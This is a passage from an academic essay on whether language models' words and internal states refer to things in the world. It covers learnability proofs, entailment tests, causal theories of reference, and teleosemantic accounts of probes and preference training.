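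Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this concession into a mathematical question. They gave the learner an imaginary oracle, a better source than a corpus, which correctly answers whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner may ask finitely many questions about an expression and must then produce a representation of it. A separate program, which can't consult the oracle, uses the representations of two expressions to decide whether they have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds on a class of languages if the program decides correctly for every language in the class, every pair of expressions and every context where both can occur.

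The learner always succeeds if the languages are "strongly transparent", meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Ordinary arithmetic is like this, since 2+6 is 8 in any longer sum. In the proof, the learner runs through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals the expression. It then uses the position of the first match as the representation. The first match for both 2+6 and 3+5 is "8", so they get the same representation.

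The method fails when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a class of languages that differ only in the value of a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program in a language contains an ordinary number n and checks whether n is less than M. The learner has to represent "n is less than M" and "True" in a way that shows when they are equal. Suppose M is infinite and the learner tries values of n up to 1,000. The two expressions are equal every time, but they would also be equal if M were 1,001, so the learner produces the same representations for both languages. The languages differ when n is 2,000, so any program that compares these representations must be wrong about one of them. If the learner tries more values of n, the same problem arises with a larger finite M.

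This proof covers one class of languages, and other languages with context-dependent values may be learnable. Its standard is also severe, since one mistake at an astronomically large n counts as failure. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find the threshold in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. People don't meet the standard for unlimited n either. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder to learn than their examples, because the value of a word like "that" can depend on surroundings that the text doesn't describe, but they don't prove this.

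The positive result doesn't answer the mirror argument. A learner that assigns 2+6 and 3+5 the same number has captured which expressions are equal, but not what they stand for. The oracle would give identical answers on the two planets, because on each planet "east" and "the direction of sunrise" refer to the same direction. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system can't understand meaning if meaning is a matter of identifying the real object or situation that an expression refers to. Their theorems concern whether such a system could reproduce the pattern of which expressions are equal.

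Real networks can learn such structure from plain text. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained a next-token model with 87 million parameters on equations between logical formulas, such as

(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)

where T is true, F is false, ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or". The training text never directly stated that a formula was T or F. Afterwards, a probe (a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations) could tell whether two new formulas had the same value 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for an untrained network. This worked only when the text contained enough clues to what the equals sign meant. If the researchers left out equations of a formula with itself, accuracy dropped to chance. It dropped to about 80% when they changed the language so that the values of T and F depended on context.

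This small language also has a reversed interpretation, in which T means false, F means true, ∧ means "or" and ∨ means "and". Every formula then changes its value, so any two that were equal remain equal, and every equation in the training text is still true. In the example above, both sides change from false to true. The model also completed equations with the right letter 97% of the time, and the right letter is the same under either interpretation. It had learned to calculate with T and F from text that doesn't determine which of them means true.

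Other networks have missed distinctions that their text did contain. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) trained much smaller networks on logical formulas and compared how they represented each symbol. The networks nearly always separated "not" from the other symbols, probably because "not" applies to one formula rather than two, but they mostly failed to separate "and" from "or", which occupy the same positions. Even when the text listed the truth values after each formula, only one of the four networks separated them perfectly. Because these networks were so small, their failure is weak evidence about larger ones, and Traylor and colleagues looked only at the representations of individual symbols.

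### Recovering entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". Entailment is a relation between meanings, but it may affect what people write, because people tend to say what they believe and avoid stating the obvious. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about speakers, a model that gave every text its true probability would contain enough information to decide whether one sentence entails another.

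Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Suppose speakers are equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two, and at each step they pick with equal chance from "John has a cat", "John has two cats" and stopping, leaving out any sentence they think false. Only a speaker who believes in two cats can start with "two cats". That speaker has three options each time, so following it with "a cat" and repeating it both have a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.037. The two are equal, and the entailment holds. In the other direction, "a cat" followed by "two cats" also has a probability of 0.037, but "a cat" twice has 0.120, because speakers who believe in one cat can say that too. "A cat" does not entail "two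 cats".

Nobody talks like this, so the main theorem assumes speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's advice to be informative without saying more than necessary. For them the condition becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. Each side compares adding y with stopping. On the right, y comes straight after itself and so adds no information. If the two sides are equal, y adds none after x either. (An erratum notes that the test can also give this result when the two sentences almost contradict each other.)

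Perfect probabilities are hard to obtain. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting alone would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the number GPT-3 trained on. Ten-word sentences would require ten million times as many. A neural network can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but the researchers doubted that the networks of the time did this well enough.

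Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the test in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* on models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled. The scores separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance on all the general datasets, but in the wrong direction. The theory implies that an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it is redundant, but the models gave entailed sentences relatively high probabilities. Models that predicted text better usually showed this reversed pattern more clearly, and in one model the pattern strengthened sharply after about a billion tokens of training.

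A likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's ideal speaker would. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.9% of sampled sentences followed from the five before them. On a conservative estimate, the figure would be below 0.005% if speakers always avoided redundancy. Most of the examples repeated a point for emphasis or stated a conclusion. Allowing for repetition did not explain the reversal, but allowing for conclusions might. That account is unfinished, and it would also have to explain why the original test worked better for sentences with "and" and "or".

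This is good evidence that next-token training leads models to pick up information about entailment, which many people would count as part of meaning. It is weaker evidence that anyone could recover meaning from text alone, because the researchers used human labels to find out which way to read the scores. It also doesn't answer the mirror argument, because "The town is east of the river" entails "The river is west of the town" on both planets.

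### Meaning as a role, and thought without senses

Conceptual role semantics holds that a word's meaning is its place in a network of inferences. Part of its appeal is that the two planets are no problem for it, because "east" has the same place in the network on both. Piantadosi and Hill use this theory to defend language models. According to Millière and Buckner, Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent, so reference can't be what gives them their meaning.

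The view had critics long before language models, and Millière and Buckner list several of their objections. If every connection contributes to a word's meaning, changing one belief might slightly change the meaning of everything else. It is also hard to see how relations among symbols could determine when a sentence is true. Ned Block, who developed the view in the 1980s, wondered whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it.

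The difficulty about truth matters most for judgment. Suppose a walker on Earth and a walker on the mirror planet each set off in the direction we call east, and each says, "I am walking east." Only the walker on Earth is right. The two sentences have the same role, so role alone can't determine whether they are true. A defender of conceptual roles can reply that meaning has two parts, role and reference, and that text supplies the first. That seems reasonable, and role may be most of the meaning of a word like "justice". But judging that a bridge is closed means taking something to be true of that bridge, which requires reference as well as role.

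Block's own version of the theory also included a concept's connections to what a thinker perceives and does. A text-trained model doesn't perceive or act in any straightforward sense, so it would also lack part of the role. Whether this rules out thought altogether depends on whether thinking requires senses. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 that it does not, and that there could in principle be "pure thinkers", beings that can think but not sense anything. He concluded that a lack of senses doesn't prove that language models aren't thinkers, though he did not claim that they are. He also accepted that what a pure thinker could think about would be significantly limited.

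Such a being could plausibly think about arithmetic, as it could on Evans's account, but probably not about the direction of sunrise. But a language model isn't cut off from the world in the way a pure thinker might be, because its text came from people, many of whom had seen the sun rise. On the mirror planet, other people had seen it rise on the opposite side.

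## Whether models' words inherit reference from human speakers

If words inherit their reference from earlier speakers, "east" could refer to different directions in the output of the two identical models. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this idea of inherited reference in the 1970s. Philosophers call their theory externalism because it makes reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. If it applies to language models, their words could refer to things the models have never perceived.

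### How a name reaches people who know little about its bearer

Many philosophers before Kripke thought that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. On this view, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because the speaker knows him as, say, the teacher of Alexander. Kripke objected that people often know too little for this to work. He imagined someone who has heard of Richard Feynman but knows only that he is a famous physicist. That description fits many people, including Murray Gell-Mann, but if this person says "Feynman lived in California", the statement is still about Feynman.

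In Kripke's explanation, somebody first gives the name to its bearer, as parents do with a baby, or stipulates that it belongs to whoever fits a certain description. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on. The speaker in the marketplace refers to Feynman because the chain of people who passed on the name leads back to him, even if the speaker has forgotten where the name came from.

A speaker's information can also be false. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025) describes Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist who claims he was not born in the United States. Martha can repeat the claim, ask whether it is true, or ask who Obama is. In each case she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

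Putnam made similar points about words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this person uses it. Putnam explained this by saying that ordinary speakers defer to experts. He also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

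### Luke, the ants and the model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a student who has just seen Peano's name for the first time in a one-sentence article, sends the same words in a text message. Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, so Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. The ants haven't said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke differs from the ants because the name he uses has a history that leads back through other people to Peano.

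A model trained on the same article might produce the same sentence. Bender and Koller would point out that the model received only form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms it received have histories, which can determine what a word refers to even if the model has no access to them. The mirror argument doesn't undermine this reply, because the people who wrote the text had already established which direction "east" refers to.

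Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They find the usual reasons for excluding models unconvincing, though they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Even if members of a community have to draw the usual inferences, such as concluding from "This is an elm" that it is a tree, a model is well placed to learn these because they are connections between words.

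They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to other people only by a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse normally, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. This is a good reply to the view that reference requires seeing or touching things. It is weaker support for the claim that models refer, because Izzy has a human brain and we readily assume that he means something by his messages.

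### Whether each link needs an intention

Kripke held that a person who learns a name joins the chain only if they intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has taken over its sound but not its reference. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a simple appeal to history leaves out this condition, and that history can't explain reference without it.

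Ostertag's example is "water". The word's history explains why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since nobody on Earth has come across XYZ. But history doesn't explain why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone has talked about contained oxygen too. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve the problem either. Chemists also ask for a glass of water, and even in the laboratory the purity they have in mind varies with the experiment, so something would have to determine which of their uses the rest of us defer to.

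This is a convincing objection to the idea that causal history alone fixes what a word refers to, but it mostly concerns how the causal chain begins. Human speakers had somehow made "water" stand for the liquid, and not for the oxygen in it, long before anyone trained a language model. A later user of the word might inherit that reference without having to fix it again. The important issue for models is therefore whether anything can join an existing chain without intending to. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other speakers, but doubts that either condition holds.

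Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that their words refer anyway. People use familiar names automatically, without forming a new intention each time, so an established name should keep its reference unless the speaker decides to use it differently, which a model can't do. Learning a name takes more, because something has to keep the new use in line with the old one. In people, that is the intention Kripke described. In a language model, Koch argues, it is the design, since developers build models to use words as the training text uses them.

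Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks this misdescribes training. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant, and training likewise treats people's posts only as data about word sequences. On this view, nobody has passed a name to the model. Wheeler still thinks the model's output has meaning, because its designers intended it to produce true answers. A thermostat's display can be correct about the temperature for the same reason, although the thermostat intends nothing.

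In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers a similar objection from the philosopher Mitchell Green by saying that the argument concerns what developers built models to do, and that the mechanism can be quite unlike a person's. That seems right. The training procedure takes no account of which man "Feynman" refers to, but Kripke's condition doesn't require the speaker to know that either, only to keep using the name for the same person.

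A harder problem for Koch is that many names have several bearers. People have used "Napoleon" for an emperor and for a pig in a novel by George Orwell. A design that keeps the model's use of a name in line with human use must also link each sentence to one of these chains of use. Readers can usually tell from context which Napoleon is relevant, but it is less clear whether context alone can settle the reference when nobody intended anything.

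In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Jessica Pepp argues that reference does not require an intention. Millière and Buckner report that Pepp uses cases of involuntary reference and the way children use language to argue that mechanical repetition can pass a name on. Pepp's talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* distinguishes two sources of meaning: the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words, and the language the words belong to. Human speech gets its meaning from both, whereas a model's output gets it only from the language. According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg similarly holds that a model's sentences get their standard meaning by deference to the linguistic community, but that the model lacks the "original intentionality" that agency and conscious understanding require.

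### The argument that models' output is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all these routes to meaning. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

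Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to be saying something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would nevertheless call her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and even within English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto and perhaps about a car in London. Something has to settle which conventions apply, and they argue that the speaker's intention does. This intention may be implicit, since a child can have it without being able to describe it.

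They give several reasons for denying that models have even implicit intentions. Software first cuts text into tokens, which often don't match units of meaning. It then represents each token by a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same list whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training teaches the model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about tokens.

These reasons are weaker than the examples about Sita. The model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" in every sentence, but as Millière and Buckner explain, each layer of the network revises that list according to the surrounding words. The model can therefore represent "bat" differently in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. And it is an instance of the redescription fallacy to infer that a model has beliefs only about tokens because it was trained on tokens. Whether a model has anything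 like an implicit intention depends on what its internal states do, so finding out requires examining them.

Koch, Pepp and Borg deny that meaning always requires an intention in whoever, or whatever, produces the words. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that a speaker may need a "lightweight" intention to use words as the community does, but they consider it an open question whether models can have one. If models can, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about models fails even if meaning does require an intention.

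Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other examples show a limit to what models could inherit. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the history of the word "she" doesn't determine which woman was wearing the glasses, or whose glasses they were. Similarly, no chain of speakers connects "the bridge" in "The bridge is closed" to one particular bridge, as a chain connects "Feynman" to one man. If a driver has just asked a model about the Severn Bridge, the question may supply the reference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for outputs that depend on a user's words in this way. Otherwise, the inheritance view explains much better how a model could refer to Feynman than how it could refer to an unnamed bridge.

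Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why models' answers are so useful if they mean nothing. They suggest that readers treat the text as though a competent speaker had produced it, and so give it "ersatz meaning". A reader who has asked about flying mammals will take "bat" to mean the animal, and usually learn something true by doing so.

### Photocopies, libraries and new names

The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page of his biography refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative meaning. They define basic meaning as meaning that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. They examine the view, which they call bibliotechnism, that language models, like libraries and printing presses, only transmit what people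 have written, so their words have only derivative meaning.

Unlike a photocopier, which reproduces whole sentences, a language model composes new ones. To explain how a new sentence could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that copies single words at random from human writing. Each word keeps its meaning. But if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sequence as a whole would mean nothing, because the word order would be an accident. Next they consider a program that replaces the name in a human sentence, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

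A sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, so preserving grammar isn't always enough to make copied words meaningful as a sentence. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model also preserves intelligibility. It produces intelligible text because it learned from intelligible text, and it would produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. On their view, the copied words combine to form meaningful sentences because of this dependence, whether or not the sentences are true.

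Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a community could use the same sentences as English speakers but mean something entirely different by them. They conclude that a language model isn't sensitive to intelligibility, because training on that community's writing would produce the same model as training on ours. This objection seems to fail, since the example changes what the sentences mean but not whether they are intelligible. A photocopier would also make identical copies of the two communities' books, yet each copy would keep the meaning of its original.

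Lederman and Mahowald see a more serious difficulty in names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model couldn't have inherited that reference. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which nobody could have referred to before because they didn't exist.

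A defender of bibliotechnism could look for a human intention elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and raise an objection to each.

| Whose intention might give the new name its reference | Objection |
|---|---|
| The people whose feedback shaped the model in post-training | A base model could probably do the task well enough for its names to refer too |
| The developers, who meant the system to produce meaningful words | Another team might build the same model just to measure the probabilities of sentences, and its names would seem to refer equally well |
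| The user who asked for a new name | A random generator could produce the same request by chance |
| The reader, who takes the name to stand for Robespierre | A reader can also understand letters that the wind has drawn in sand, which mean nothing |

They think that the reader's intention is the most promising of these.

Alternatively, the description might fix the name's reference. Kripke accepted that people can introduce names by description, and Koch thinks models could in principle do so too. The words in GPT-4's description might have inherited their reference, and together they might single out Robespierre. But if one detail were wrong, the description might fit nobody, while "Marion Starlight" would still seem to stand for Robespierre. Introducing a name by description also seems to involve deciding that the name will belong to whoever fits the description, and it is hard to see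 how a mere copying device could decide that.

Lederman and Mahowald prefer the explanation that GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour more simply than the alternatives do, while still giving accurate predictions across many circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. But someone's desire for coffee explains a trip to a café much more simply than the biology of their cells does. Supposing that GPT-4 means Robespierre likewise explains the details it gave and predicts its answers to further questions about Marion Starlight.

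The argument provides evidence of intentions only to someone who gives interpretationism some credence, as Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge. They also show just one example and assume that models can do such tasks reliably. And we can't tell from the description whether GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before it began or only produced details that came to fit him. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp suggests that something simpler than an intention might explain new names. Pepp calls it "basic reference", a capacity, independent of language, to have a particular object in mind. Pepp thinks that models might achieve it by processing their inputs and their own output.

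### Repeating a name from hearsay

If the inheritance view is right, a model that prints "Feynman lived in California" has produced a sentence about Feynman, and facts about Feynman make it true or false. A photocopy of the sentence is also about Feynman, but nobody thinks the photocopier has him in mind. Lederman and Mahowald use photocopiers to show that producing meaningful words requires no understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise ask what a model's words refer to and leave aside whether the model refers to anything by using them, as does Koch in the main part of his argument.

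This limits how much the view helps someone who thinks models grasp what their words are about. Sainsbury holds that whoever can refer to a thing can think about it, but that principle is about speakers. To apply it to a model, we would need to show that the model itself refers to Feynman, not only that its word does. Koch's point about design can't show this, because a photocopier's design also preserves the reference of every name it copies.

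A language model is more usefully compared to the speaker in the marketplace than to the photocopier. Sainsbury would say that the speaker can think about Feynman, and Evans that the speaker can refer to Feynman without knowing which man he is. A model has much more information than the speaker, easily enough to describe how Feynman's work differed from Gell-Mann's. To deny that it knows which man Feynman is, followers of Evans would have to argue that no number of facts learned from text is enough. The speaker clearly means to talk about the man other people call Feynman, but it is disputed whether a model means anything. Followers of Sainsbury would therefore have to find something in the model that has the role of the speaker's intention.

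Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples shows why grasp matters for judgment. Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it to someone else, without learning which kind of bat it is. Her report means whatever the first speaker meant, but she plausibly doesn't know what that is. If she trusts the speaker, she can believe that what she heard was true, but she still hasn't judged that an animal is stuck in the window, or that a piece of sports equipment is.

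## What would make a model's internal states be about things in the world

A photocopied name refers to its bearer, although nothing inside the photocopier is about anybody. If a language model differs from a photocopier in this respect, some of its internal states must themselves be about people and places. Philosophers have developed theories of what makes an internal state be about something, mostly by thinking about animals. These theories are naturalistic, which means they explain aboutness by causes, uses and histories, without assuming anything that already has a meaning.

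Suppose a network computes a number that is high when it processes the name of a city in France and low when it processes the name of any other city. We can call this number the France value, though in a real network it would be a pattern across many units. Two people could agree on how the France value behaves and still disagree on whether it concerns where cities are or only what people write about them.

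### Information, use and function

According to Millière and Buckner, most naturalistic theories require that a state carry information about a thing and that the system use this information. Suppose a model has an internal value that is high for cities in France. The value carries information about where a city is if the city's location in France reliably causes the value to be high, however long the chain of causes. The model uses this information if the value affects its output in a way that fits the content. For example, lowering the value for Lyon should make the model less likely to write that people there vote for the French president.

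These two conditions don't yet allow a state to be wrong. In Millière and Buckner's example, a frog has a brain state that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has represented its surroundings correctly. Most theories avoid this result by adding that the state must have the function of carrying the information. The frog's state exists today because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and it misrepresents a bee when a bee causes it.

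*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It explains the standard account of function using the heart. The heart's function is to pump blood, because animals still have hearts as a result of past hearts keeping animals alive by pumping blood. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't their function because it doesn't explain why animals still have them. Learning can give a state a function within one lifetime, by preserving the state because of something it does. A state can also fail often at its function. An animal's predator detector may raise many false alarms, since missing one predator could be fatal, but each false alarm is still a mistake.

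In a language model, training is the selection process, so what the France value is about depends on what it did during training that caused it to be kept.

### Tracing an error to a wrong value

Researchers can test directly whether a model's activations carry a piece of information and whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner's survey illustrates this with grammatical number. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should choose "are" over "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To test for information, researchers train a probe to tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, and try it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but the model might not use it. To test for use, researchers remove the information about number, leave the rest as intact as they can, and see whether the verbs stop agreeing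 with their subjects. When Lasri and colleagues removed this information in a 2022 experiment that the survey cites, the model got worse at agreement.

Passing both tests doesn't show that a state can be wrong. The swelling of a wooden door carries information about humidity and determines whether the door sticks. Drying the wood would free the door, much as an intervention on a network changes its output. But if a leaking pipe swells the door on a dry day, the door isn't wrong about the weather, because nothing selected its swelling for registering humidity. A state's function depends on how it came to be there, which probes and interventions don't show because they test only what the state does now.

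Once a theory of function supplies a standard of correctness, researchers can check whether a particular error came from a wrong internal value. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and the probe's scores run from −1 for plural to +1 for singular. If the score is +0.8, the internal value was right and the error arose later. If the score is −0.8, the researchers shift the activations until the probe reads +0.8, changing as little else as possible. If the model then writes "is", the wrong value probably caused the wrong verb. Millière and Buckner count this as evidence of misrepresentation, though further findings could overturn that conclusion.

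Grammatical number is an easy case because a model needs it to predict the next verb, so next-token training plausibly gives some internal state the function of tracking it. But a subject's number is a fact about the text, unlike a city's location.

Suppose a model writes that Geneva is in France. Researchers use a probe and find that the model's internal value for France is high. When they lower it, the model writes "Switzerland" instead, so they have found the cause of the false sentence. To say that the value itself was wrong, they must also assume that it is supposed to track where Geneva is. The value was right if it is supposed to track what people write about Geneva and many people carelessly put the city in France.

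### The world's imprint on text

People have meant several things by "grounding", and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five of them.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "Lyon" to | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The city of Lyon | Nothing, since this is the connection in dispute |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements | What makes the stored sights be of Lyon |
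| Relational | Other words, such as "France" and "Rhône" | What connects any of these words to things |
| Communicative | A conversation partner's use of the name | Where each speaker's meaning comes from |
| Epistemic | Entries in a database | What makes the entries be about Lyon |

They argue that only referential grounding would solve Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. They allow that logical words such as "and" might get their whole meaning from their relations to other words. The argument is convincing against a system that only attaches stored pictures to words. It is less fair to Harnad's later account, because someone who can recognise and handle a ferry is connected to the ferry as well as to a stored picture of one.

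On the information condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the world shapes what people write. People who live in Lyon pay French taxes, catch trains to Paris and write about both, so the words that occur near "Lyon" depend partly on where the city is. Word order can carry information too, as in "Veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered"), where the verbs follow the order of the events. The model is linked to the city through writers, but people are linked to many things in the same way. Most people who can think about enriched uranium, for example, have never been near any. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model depends entirely on such links, which is a substantial difference from animals.

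This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it establishes little, because every effect carries information about its causes. The France value carries information about where cities are, where writers think they are, and which words the writers chose. Only its function could make it about one of these rather than the others.

### What prediction selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that next-token training alone may sometimes select internal states because they track the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network can save capacity by keeping track of the situation itself. Suppose the training text mentions 200 French cities, and 50 things are true of each because it is in France, such as its currency and dialling code. A network could store 10,000 separate associations between cities and facts, or it could store each city's country and the 50 facts about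 France, which is only 250 items. Training favours networks that predict well with limited capacity, so it should favour the shorter list, which includes the France value.

They make this claim tentatively and only for limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to encode the positions of the pieces from records of Othello games. Writing about cities is not constrained as strictly as play in a board game, where the rules determine which moves are legal.

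They also suggest that a prompt can set a task whose correct answers depend on something outside language. Given "Lyon: yes, Turin: no, Nantes: yes, Geneva:", a model may infer that the task is to say which cities are in France, and activate internal patterns that suit it. This is a weaker case of selection, because the model gets no feedback on whether its answer about Geneva is right. It is therefore unclear whether the patterns were selected for matching the world or only for fitting the examples.

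Millière and Buckner note that in 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that predicting text could give internal states a function involving the world. His reason was that the function of a part depends on what the whole system is for. If a system is for continuing text, the function of its states is to help it do that, and the information they need is about text. The doubt doesn't apply to every system that communicates in text. A chatbot built to diagnose patients, for example, would need information about the patients.

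The Geneva example supports Butlin. If most passages that name Geneva's country wrongly say it is France, a high France value for Geneva lowers the loss, just as predicting "Sydney" does where most writers call it Australia's capital. Training would therefore preserve the supposed error. A more sophisticated network might have one state for where Geneva is and another for how careless the writer is, and there would seem to be more reason to say that the location state is about the city. But a state that tracked what careful writers say about Geneva would improve the predictions just as much.

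Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to doubts of this kind by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. A model's proximate function is to predict tokens, but doing so might serve an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately. Similarly, heart muscle contracts in order to pump blood. But a heart that contracts without pumping blood has failed, and the animal dies, whereas nothing in a base model's training counts it as a failure when the model correctly predicts a false sentence about Geneva. For statements about cities, then, Butlin's doubt seems stronger than the reply.

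Goldstein and Levinstein reject the more general argument that language models can't represent the world because their training only taught them to predict words. They think the interesting questions are how models represent the world and which things in it they represent. Their view is compatible with a narrow form of Butlin's doubt, because texts are part of the world too. The France value could represent something about texts without representing where any city is.

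In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about a simpler system. (Teleosemantic theories base content on function.) He analyses one algorithm for producing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, and argues that an embedding describes the contexts in which its word appears. The embedding of "Lyon" would then be correct if it reflected those contexts, even if every writer had put the city in the wrong country. But this analysis doesn't automatically apply to assistants, which have also had post-training.

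### What human preferences add

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard post-training as their most straightforward argument. In a simplified example that they use, raters compare two answers to the same question and consider only which is more truthful. A common method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to lower the loss

L = −ln σ(β(w − l))

where w is the change, since this stage of training began, in the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the preferred answer, and l is the same change for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developers choose.

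Suppose the question is which country Geneva is in, raters prefer "Switzerland" to "France", and β is 1. At the start, w and l are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of "Switzerland" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of "France" from 0.6 to 0.3, then w − l is 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22. If a high France value was helping to produce the wrong answer, training will tend to reduce that value for Geneva or weaken its effect on the answer.

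Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such training preserves states because they carry information about the world that helps the model give true answers. The France value would then have the function of tracking where cities are, and a high value for Geneva would be a mistake. It could have this function even if the model were unreliable, just as a frog's perception can have the function of detecting prey even if the frog often misses.

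However, the formula includes only two answers and a preference between them, with no term for where Geneva is. If the raters had preferred "France", training would have pushed just as hard in the other direction. So the argument depends on what explains the raters' preferences. Geneva's location helps explain why training preserved one value and not another if the raters looked it up in an atlas, but not if they chose the answer that sounded more confident.

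The argument also has to apply to the particular state. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the preference training emphasised accuracy. If the raters only ever compared recipes, the France value may have survived because nothing disturbed it. It would then have no function in post-training, just as the thump of a heart has no function in keeping an animal alive.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states are about anything, since base models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states are about anything doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. That seems right, because a frog's states can be about flies even though its abilities are modest.

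More strangely, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a network's states would not be about anything if its random starting values happened to match those of a fully trained assistant exactly, because no training had selected those states. The network would still answer every question about Geneva as the assistant does and pass the same probe and intervention tests. On their view, if a base model came to match the assistant by luck, its states would have only the functions that training on prediction had given them.

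This reliance on history seems implausible if we expect a difference in content to show up in what a system can do. But it offers an answer to the mirror argument. Although the models on the two planets are identical, the people who rated their answers meant different directions by "east".

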